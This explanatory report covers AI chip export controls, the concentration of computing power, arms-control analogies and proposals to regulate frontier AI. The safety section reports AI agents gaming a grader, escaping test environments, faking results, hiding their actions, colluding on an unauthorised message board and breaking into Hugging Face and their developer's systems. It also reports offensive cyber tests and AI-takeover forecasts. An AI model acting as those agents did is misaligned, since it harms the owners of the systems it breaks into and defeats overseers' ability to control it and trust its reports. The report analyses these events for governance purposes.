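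In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. Experts spent five months designing the hardest, a well-secured network with no deliberate way in, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken it over without human help in all 23 of their completed runs. An older OpenAI model had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical cost of a successful run with the newer Astra as $168.

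The test favoured the attacker because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching or responding, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A hospital with old computers and a small IT department is probably an easier target than the network the models beat.

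This ability is close enough to a weapon that governments have good reason to worry about who gets it. But it also helps people defend against attacks that use it, whereas a nuclear weapon can deter an attack but can't make a city bombproof. Before releasing Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic gave it to selected defenders. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, one of them 27 years old. Once a company fixes such a flaw, nobody can use it against the company again. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI makes the same case for its own models, saying that defenders are "often outnumbered and under-resourced".

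Defenders benefit only if they get the model first and act quickly. Haigh wants organisations to fix flaws within hours, which many can't do. They may not have long, since AISI thinks comparable abilities could appear in open-weight models in 2027. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. AISI later measured a narrower gap, but that was before the latest jumps.

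The tests also suggest that chip controls do little to limit an attacker who already has a capable model. At $168 a run, a thousand runs would cost about $168,000, which many criminal groups could afford, let alone a government. As Patel argued, more chips would still help someone attack a million targets at once.

An attacker also doesn't need its own chips. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80% to 90% of a spying campaign that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into roughly four. The group used an American model running on someone else's chips, so only the provider could have stopped it, by spotting and refusing the requests. Providers are getting better at this but aren't reliable yet. OpenAI reports that, in tests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden hacking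 requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Can arms control work for AI?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, agree that AI is vital to military power but reject the nuclear model. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that takes a hard line on arms control, they call it a "category error" to treat AI as a set of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inventory would not show the difference. They want the United States to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as much as it can, including chips, cloud access, software and skilled people, without any treaty. They expect that China would sign a treaty and cheat.

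Hochberg has founded and sold several semiconductor companies, and the plan includes promoting American industry. The two authors also disclose that Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument. Anthropic, which makes Claude, favours strict chip controls, although the authors' own views would probably have led them to the same conclusion.

Dodge and Hochberg are right about models and what people do with them, but mostly wrong about chips. BIS already counts and caps chips, both in its H200 quota and in its limit on rented computing. Their policy needs the same information as a treaty would, because officials can't deny chips to China if they can't find out where the chips are, least of all the "chips already in the wild" that Dodge and Hochberg want to control.

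A better reason to doubt arms control is that countries rarely give up something valuable. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre point out that most countries have banned chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their far worse nuclear weapons because they are more useful. They think a regime to "bottle up" AI would probably fail, though countries might agree to ban particular military uses or restrict hardware. Any agreement would need careful wording. Before the First World War, European governments banned gas released from projectiles, and in 1915 Germany released it from canisters instead. Nvidia found a similar gap in US export controls when it slowed the links on its chips for China.

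Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, writes that arms control has depended on things governments could see, such as tests, numbers of weapons or their use in war. Binding treaties cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whereas the internet has mainly informal understandings and industrial automation has no controls. She expects advanced AI to follow the pattern of the internet and automation. That seems likely for software, but data centres are visible, so they could be an exception.

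History also suggests that China wouldn't join a system designed to keep it behind. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the offer as a way to preserve America's lead, according to a study Hatz reviews. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Hatz thinks such lessons are useful even though the technologies differ, and this one applies directly to chip controls.

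### What each view implies

If chips are like uranium, the present American rules are far too loose. Under nuclear-style controls, every export would need a licence, inspectors would visit data centres everywhere, and the US government would not allow H200 sales to China in return for a 25% cut. Countries that accepted inspection would get chips for peaceful use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar bargain, with chip registries and auditable records, but acknowledges that the nuclear version failed to stop North Korea from building weapons. The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to this than anything since, but the US government dropped it before it took effect, partly because allies objected.

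Dodge and Hochberg's view leads to denying access as widely as possible and not negotiating. This suits a government that expects to stay ahead, but they cite estimates that America's hold on key technologies will weaken over five to ten years, and they say little about what happens afterwards.

People who see AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology prefer rules on how it is used. AI Frontiers suggests bodies like those that set standards for medicines and aviation. Klyman and Piliero want governments to promise restraint, as Barack Obama and Xi Jinping did in 2015 when they agreed not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. That precedent isn't very encouraging, since by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

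The cyber tests fit best with the view that export controls are a way to gain time. Denying China the newest chips probably delays its best models somewhat, and defenders can use the delay to repair their systems with American models. On this view, BIS should concentrate on the best chips and the largest clusters, and relax its limits as older chips stop making a difference. The H200 decision then depends on how many months of warning the sales would take away, and the United States should judge the controls partly by how many flaws its hospitals, banks and utilities fix in the meantime.

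## Do the controls centralise control over computing power?

The controls have given one government a large say over who may have advanced AI chips. They have done much less to concentrate ownership of the chips in a few companies. A handful of firms already designed, made and owned most of the world's AI computing power before October 2022, and the rising cost of AI has since concentrated ownership further. But some of the rules favour the largest American companies, and Congress is considering more like them.

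### The companies that make the chips

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs account for more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need.

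Export controls didn't create these positions. ASML already had no competitor in extreme-ultraviolet lithography when BIS issued the first chip rules, and the rules could work only because there were so few suppliers. Memory is a partial exception. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American controls closed that market. By the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were using nearly all the world's supply. They would probably have bought most of it anyway, because their demand was growing so fast, but they no longer had to compete with Chinese buyers.

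Nvidia now faces more competition, mainly from Google, one of its customers. Google designs AI chips with the American company Broadcom, which shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. AI developers can therefore rent alternatives to Nvidia's chips. This competition does less to make foreign governments independent, since TSMC makes both companies' chips and American export rules apply to both.

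### The countries and companies that have them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States, about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, and 18% to everyone else. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), gives the often-repeated figure of 90% for the two countries combined, but that figure comes from Epoch data published in June 2025. The American share is similar when measured by electricity. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts 9.2 of the 13.8 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity identified in 2024, or 67%, in the United States. Counting data centres is less informative because a small server hall counts the same as a giant campus. By that count, Germany has more than China, 529 against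 449.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates China's total at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, or 14% of the roughly 20 million worldwide, though it could be anywhere from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers supplied about a third of the computing power inside China. So the controls have probably reduced China's share, but smuggling and renting have offset a good part of the reduction.

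China's data centres are also smaller. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest, and Epoch AI puts its computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, a Tennessee data centre run by Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. The site figures below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The capacity of Colossus 2 is calculated from the 7% figure.

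| | Horinger (Huawei) | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, in H100s | 81,000 | about 1.2 million |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
| Capacity per megawatt, in H100s | about 480 | about 1,200 |
| Planned power | 351 megawatts (2028) | 1,531 megawatts (2027) |

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do much less computing with each unit of electricity. The controls probably account for a large part of that difference, since they keep Huawei from using TSMC's best production lines. They don't explain why American companies can afford a site as large as Colossus 2. A campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic has even more power, at 1,037 megawatts.

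Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter. If Chinese companies had owned 15% without export controls, about three times their actual share, and everyone else's share had shrunk in proportion, the five American companies would still have owned about 64%. The controls may therefore have added several percentage points to their share, but the five would own most of the world's AI computing power without them.

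Cost explains more of the concentration of computing power than the controls do. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs nearly $40 billion to build. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Few companies can raise the growing sums needed each year to compete.

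The companies that develop frontier models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, and Anthropic rents from Google, which sells a competing model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they were using 6.1 million, about a third of the world's total. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's could be off by a million chips. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers could take a much larger share within a few years.

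Export controls are not the reason most countries with little computing power have so little. Until November 2026 a buyer in India or Brazil usually needed no American licence. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, maps the chips that the largest cloud companies offered for rent and sorts countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training models, "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to running finished ones, and "Compute Desert" countries host none. The study assumes that a government can regulate the computing on its territory, which is only partly true. If Microsoft runs a data centre in São Paulo, Brazilian law applies to it, but American law can also compel Microsoft to hand over data stored there.

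### How a government turns a hub into power

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how a state can use others' reliance on a network against them. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers want to connect where others already are. A state that has legal power over a hub, and agencies able to use that power, can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

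Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained records from SWIFT to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it very hard for Iran to receive payment for its oil.

AI chips fit the theory well. The hubs are Nvidia, TSMC and a few others, BIS is the agency, and the foreign-direct product rules extend American legal power to a factory in Taiwan. BIS uses a chokepoint when it blocks sales to China. The records and reports it has demanded since November 2026 are closer to a panopticon, because officials can use them to see who rents computing power and where. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June 2026 letter to Anthropic as a chokepoint closing, with a company's models as the hub.

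According to the theory, concentration came before the controls and made them possible. If ten countries had made equally good AI chips in 2022, BIS could have stopped American companies from selling to China, but China would have bought elsewhere. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Lehdonvirta has compared countries that control computing power to oil producers. If anything, the comparison understates the American position, because an oil importer can turn to dozens of sellers, while the United States claims authority over nearly every advanced AI chip made outside China.

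Some of that power depends on other governments, however. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export its machines, and the South Korean government has authority over two of the three memory makers. American chip controls would have large gaps without their cooperation and Taiwan's.

### Where the rules favour large American companies

The November 2026 exemption for buyers with an American parent gives American companies their most direct advantage. Amazon can import H100s into Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian cloud company now needs. A three-month wait for a licence matters a lot when new computing capacity doubles every nine months. The AI Diffusion Rule's standing approvals for large operators would have created a similar advantage in many more countries.

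BIS's January 2025 rule gives established chip designers an advantage because it makes chip factories presume that an unfamiliar designer's advanced chips are restricted. A new designer may have to show that its chips aren't restricted, which Nvidia and AMD don't have to do, and a factory with more orders than it can fill has little reason to wait. The rule probably hasn't changed the market much so far, because a start-up that designs AI chips has bigger problems, such as finding customers and buying scarce memory.

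Compliance also costs smaller operators more relative to their size. Suppose a data-centre operator spends $2 million a year checking customers and keeping records. At about $50,000 per chip with its server, an operator with 1,000 chips has spent $50 million on hardware, so the checks add 4% of that each year. An operator with 100,000 chips has spent $5 billion, so the same checks add 0.04%. The largest cloud companies may not need to spend that much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that cloud providers already record which chips each customer uses, and for how long, to bill them.

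Most of the smallest operators own too few chips to reach the new limit on renting to Chinese companies. The limit therefore burdens medium-sized companies most, particularly those in Southeast Asia with many Chinese customers.

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have required companies to certify that American customers had already had the chance to buy their advanced chips before they could sell them to China or another arms-embargoed country. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it that December, and it has not become law. Nvidia opposed it. Microsoft, which stood to benefit as one of the largest buyers of these chips, publicly supported it.

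The GAIN AI Act's main effect would have been to move chips from Chinese companies to American ones. Supporters presented it as a way to help start-ups and universities, but a right to buy first helps a university only if it can pay the market price, and price is usually the obstacle. The bill also would not have put American buyers ahead of allied ones, because it covered only sales to arms-embargoed countries.

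BIS adopted much of the same idea in January 2026, when it made Nvidia certify that H200 sales to China wouldn't take supply from American customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests checking this by converting chip sales into the memory and packaging they use. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and Nvidia's newer B300 has 288, so the 750,000 H200s that Washington had approved for ten Chinese companies by May hold as much memory as about 370,000 B300s. Epoch expects memory to stay scarce through 2027, so Nvidia will struggle to argue that newly made H200s take nothing from American buyers. That argument is easier to make for chips already in stock.

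The Chip Security Act, which is in the same defence package as the AI OVERWATCH Act and has not yet passed, would let the government, and probably Nvidia, keep track of where chips are after they are sold. Smaller foreign cloud companies already have to use Nvidia's own location software. Because this requirement applies only to them, customers who dislike being tracked have one more reason to choose a large American cloud.

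Tracking a chip is much less intrusive than being able to turn it off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to build thousands of tiny circuits into each chip that would stop the chip working unless it kept receiving valid licences. Whoever issued the licences could then shut down a data centre anywhere in the world. Nobody has built a working version, and one estimate is that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls and another four years to spread them widely. The Chip Security Act doesn't require an off-switch, but foreign buyers will reasonably wonder whether one comes next.

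### How other countries respond

Farrell and Newman's theory implies that a state that uses a hub against others gives them a reason to build their own. Satellite navigation is an example. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000, and it could still deny them in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that Europe built its own system despite decades of alliance with Washington. But Galileo didn't begin service until 2016, and satellite navigation technology changes far more slowly than AI chips.

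Governments are now funding their own AI projects. CNAS found one government-backed project to build national AI computing, models or datasets in January 2023, and 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026 (*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026). Europe and Central Asia had 3 state-backed AI supercomputers in 2018 and 44 in 2025, while South Asia had only 2, according to Stanford HAI. American policy is one of the causes. CNAS (2026) argues that many countries are protecting themselves in case Washington changes the rules or uses their dependence as leverage.

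So far these projects have changed who owns some of the computing power more than who supplies it. More than three-fifths of them disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partnerships involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. A government that builds its own data centre no longer depends on an American cloud company, but it still needs American permission, or at least American tolerance, to buy the next generation of chips. The share of projects without a disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since April, though some of these may have undisclosed partners.

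Investment is also concentrated, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of what governments have disclosed. The Emirates gained access to large numbers of American chips by accepting US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, so its programme has brought it closer to the United States.

Even the more ambitious national projects use far less computing power than the leading AI developers. SK Telecom, a South Korean company, trained a 519-billion-parameter model in about 73 days on at most 1,536 H200s, in a government-sponsored programme. OpenAI had the equivalent of more than a thousand times as many chips at the end of 2025. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and Colossus 2 has nearly 200 times that power capacity. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country besides the United States and China is on a credible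 path to training frontier models independently, and these figures are consistent with that.

Other countries can't yet avoid the controls by buying chips from outside the American system. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so it will have few chips to spare for foreign customers.

Open-weight models are a better option, because a government that has downloaded the weights doesn't need anyone's permission to keep using them. Most national model projects that name their starting point have adapted a foreign open-weight model to local languages or data. About three-fifths of those foreign models are American, with Meta's Llama the most common. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025 but now appear in projects in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and the Emirates. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the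 Diffusion Rule might push other countries towards a rival set of technologies led by China. Six countries is a small shift, and some may have chosen a Chinese model because it worked best in their language.

A growing number of countries train smaller models from scratch. These are well behind the best models but can be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version translates them better than one of Meta's Llama models.

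Running a large open-weight model still takes hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, which would cost about $3 million at $50,000 each. A small country can afford that, though it would need many more accelerators to serve a whole civil service. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system for running such models would cost between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars, and that adapting a model to a national language would cost a few million. They also recommend keeping the weights on the country's own machines, since a government could restrict the service that distributes them. In July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and an association representing 179 start-up founders and companies wrote to officials to argue against restricting open models as such.

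Small and middle powers can control where a model runs, what data it can access and which laws apply to it. They can also test models themselves, as Britain does. But they can't control the supply of new chips unless they hold a hub. South Korea is in a stronger position than its computing power suggests, because memory is so scarce that customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Tabassi (2026) calls the practical alternative to self-sufficiency "managed interdependence", in which countries use alliances to reduce the risks of relying on one another. For a country without a hub, this mostly means negotiating for promises, such as advance notice of new US restrictions.

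Owning chips protects a country from a cutoff for longer than renting access does. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, customers abroad lost access the same evening. If a ministry runs an open-weight model on its own H100s, a ban on new chips would have little effect for the first year or two, and then its system would slowly fall behind. That protection depends on the chips continuing to work without anyone's permission, so allied governments have a strong interest in whether Congress goes further than location checks.

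## Does centralised computing make AI safer?

A government can supervise a few owners of huge data centres more easily than thousands of owners of small ones. This makes AI safer only if the government does supervise them, and American law currently requires very little of the companies that own or rent most of the world's AI chips. In 2026, OpenAI, one of the heaviest users of those chips, took two months to notice that its own AI systems were hacking other computers.

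### Why few holders are easier to oversee

According to Sastry and colleagues, computing power is physical, countable and scarce, so a government can find out who is building powerful AI, steer chips towards uses it wants to encourage, and cut off companies that break the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that a regulator would need to watch only 5 to 10 companies. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers, whereas nuclear-related goods under export control have between 6 and 59. A government could therefore make access to large numbers of chips depend on good behaviour. A developer that wanted enough chips to train a frontier model would first have to tell the regulator, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually get approval.

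The small number of developers also affects how to write the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the large companies rather than their individual models. The United States already does this with banks and insurers, whose products change faster than rules about products can. Limits on individual models go out of date quickly, and a model's abilities now depend partly on the software around it and the computing power used to run it.

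There is some evidence that having few developers helps make AI safer. In May 2026 METR, a small non-profit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, published a survey of the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It documented 44 incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from test environments, faked results or tried to hide what they had done. METR could cover much of the frontier because it had to persuade only four companies to take part.

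### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI had been testing them on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible. The agents divided up the work of looking for ways to fool the automated grader, and attacking Hugging Face became part of that work, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had talked to each other on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents also got into a cluster of OpenAI's own computers and exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet.

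A regulator could easily have found OpenAI, but it had no way of knowing what was happening inside the company, and neither did OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI's agents had worked their way through several systems over two months before they reached Hugging Face. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, complained that reporting such incidents was still voluntary. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but there is no federal equivalent.

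OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation. It let three researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, into its offices for a few days and limited their investigation to the week of the Hugging Face attack. They still produced a 91-page report, and OpenAI published its own, thinner account of the full two months. Outsiders have little bargaining power because no university can afford to train a comparable model and repeat the experiment. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, which only the developer can allow.

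The investigators also had more material than people could read in the time, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The investigators didn't notice the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have caught it. This illustrates a problem raised by critics of concentration. If only a few models are good enough to check other models, a flaw they share can undermine both the work and the checks on it.

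It is harder to say whether competition caused the failure. OpenAI slowed some of its research afterwards while it improved its security and monitoring, which suggests it had been moving too fast for its own safeguards. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally disobedient but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Both are judgements about how quickly AI abilities will grow, and neither person claims the July agents could have carried out such a takeover.

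### Checking what the chips are doing

If governments ever agreed to limit dangerous AI training, each would want proof that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could get that proof by monitoring chips. They would first locate the chips through declarations and visits, then use cameras or location signals to make sure none leave. They would set aside sites too small to matter. At each remaining site, the operator would have to account for enough of its chips' working hours to show that the unaccounted hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

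Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations. The chips can run for a combined 7.2 million hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 90% of that time, 720,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. At 40% of peak speed, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the owner could secretly run about 10^24 operations in the unexplained hours, a hundredth of the limit. But an owner who could train one model across a hundred such sites could reach the limit in a month using only their unexplained hours. Scher and Thiergart think developers are getting better at training across sites, and that inspectors may have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

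One favoured way around the problem is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it and very slow links to the outside, fast enough to send answers to users but too slow to share the results of training. American export rules tried something similar with link speed in 2022, and Nvidia evaded them by slowing its links a little. This limit would be far lower, and inspectors would check it.

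Inspecting data centres could start at once if governments allowed it, but most of the more sophisticated methods need years of research. Software can already recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but only when the operator isn't trying to fool it. The same paper finds that the methods a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chips, are the least developed. They could take more than five years to build and spread widely, and by then China may be making enough good chips of its own that putting meters in American and Taiwanese chips would no longer cover everyone's hardware.

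### Does a lead buy time?

Many supporters of chip controls argue that a country that is ahead in AI has time to slow down and make its AI safe. This is true only if the controls produce a lead, the companies that hold it slow down, and the extra time is long enough for safety research to succeed.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. It adds perhaps two months to that gap because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers seem to close roughly half of that lead by training on the answers of American models. They also save money by waiting, since the specialised training material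 that American laboratories buy at a premium gets much cheaper a few months later.

Export controls account for part of the gap in computing power, though American companies would own most of the world's AI chips even without them. In testimony to the Senate in June, Feith (2026) estimated that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and said the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

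A slowdown might shorten the lead by less than you'd expect. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, each one is worth a little over three months. American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would then still be about four months ahead. ChinaTalk also argues that if they held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy for about that long, and the gap might hardly change. That argument applies to delays in releasing models to the public. Delaying release does little about a model that is dangerous while its developer is still testing it, which is what happened in July.

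The weakest step is getting the companies to slow down, because the American companies that lead China are also competing with each other. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that pauses for six months could lose its place to an American rival even if China gained no ground on the United States.

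Anthropic slowed down a little in November 2026. It postponed the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others, though Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Reuters reports that OpenAI had shelved a model in September after it did badly in alignment tests. Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

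Two leading developers have given up some speed for safety, but the effect on when dangerous AI arrives is probably tiny. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's delay pushes back dangerous abilities by two or three days. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. He thinks his model slightly understates it.

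Estimates of the time needed also differ. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" would let developers greatly reduce the risk. Even that is longer than the present lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If he is right, chip controls alone can't provide enough time, however well BIS enforces them.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that companies shouldn't be left to decide this for themselves. He wants Congress to require frontier developers to assess the risks whenever they start training a new model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk,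 under a defined procedure meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

He also proposes a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future models, although safety work would be exempt. The aim is to stop AI from building its own successors faster than people can study them. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Lifland's estimates of the delays, which he stresses are very uncertain, are:

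| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The delays are modest partly because a company can keep using its previous model for research while it waits. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer delay. He would also cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, whereas Amodei would rather block models that pass certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A cap would be easier to check because inspectors can count chips, while under Amodei's approach they would have to argue with the developer about whether its safety had improved enough.

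Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the reporting rules would have much force, since a developer could satisfy the law with a risk assessment that revealed little. He also says that the evaluators already inside AI companies aren't getting the full access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

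David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, calls the whole effort regulatory capture, meaning that an industry is shaping regulation to suit itself. He made the charge against Anthropic in 2025 and repeated it after Amodei's September essay. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which he says Anthropic and OpenAI have a "duopoly" at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. He accuses them of wanting an antitrust exemption so that they can form a cartel, and approval rules that would replace their liability for harm. He also says METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff mean it isn't independent.

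Anthropic's November delay shows that Sacks was right about permission, but Google's releases suggest why one company's restraint doesn't settle the matter. His complaint about liability doesn't fit the November proposal, in which Amodei says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued. The rules would also apply only to frontier companies, so start-ups wouldn't face compliance costs until they grew.

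The charge is stronger against Amodei's support for three export-control bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Tighter controls would hurt Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic, so he would gain from the bills whether or not they made anyone safer, though that doesn't make them bad policy.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects instead that nobody would control the officials who control the AI companies. This problem had already come up in the spring, when the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model. The White House had no specific legal authority to do so, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which quotes the former White House adviser Dean Ball calling the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The June letter that took two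 of Anthropic's models off the market came soon afterwards. A law with published criteria would limit officials more than the present arrangement. Lifland expects disputed judgements either way, since nobody can yet measure these risks well, but he prefers them to letting the companies judge themselves.

### One Western project

Some people would go further and merge the leading Western efforts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues for a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies, which would do its largest training runs at a few heavily guarded sites. The companies would no longer race each other, so the partnership could use the national lead to develop AI more slowly. It would also have fewer places to defend against spies. The paper judged in 2024 that no AI company's security could reliably stop a criminal gang, let alone a foreign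 state. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 internal problems in a security review, which suggests that there was a lot to fix.

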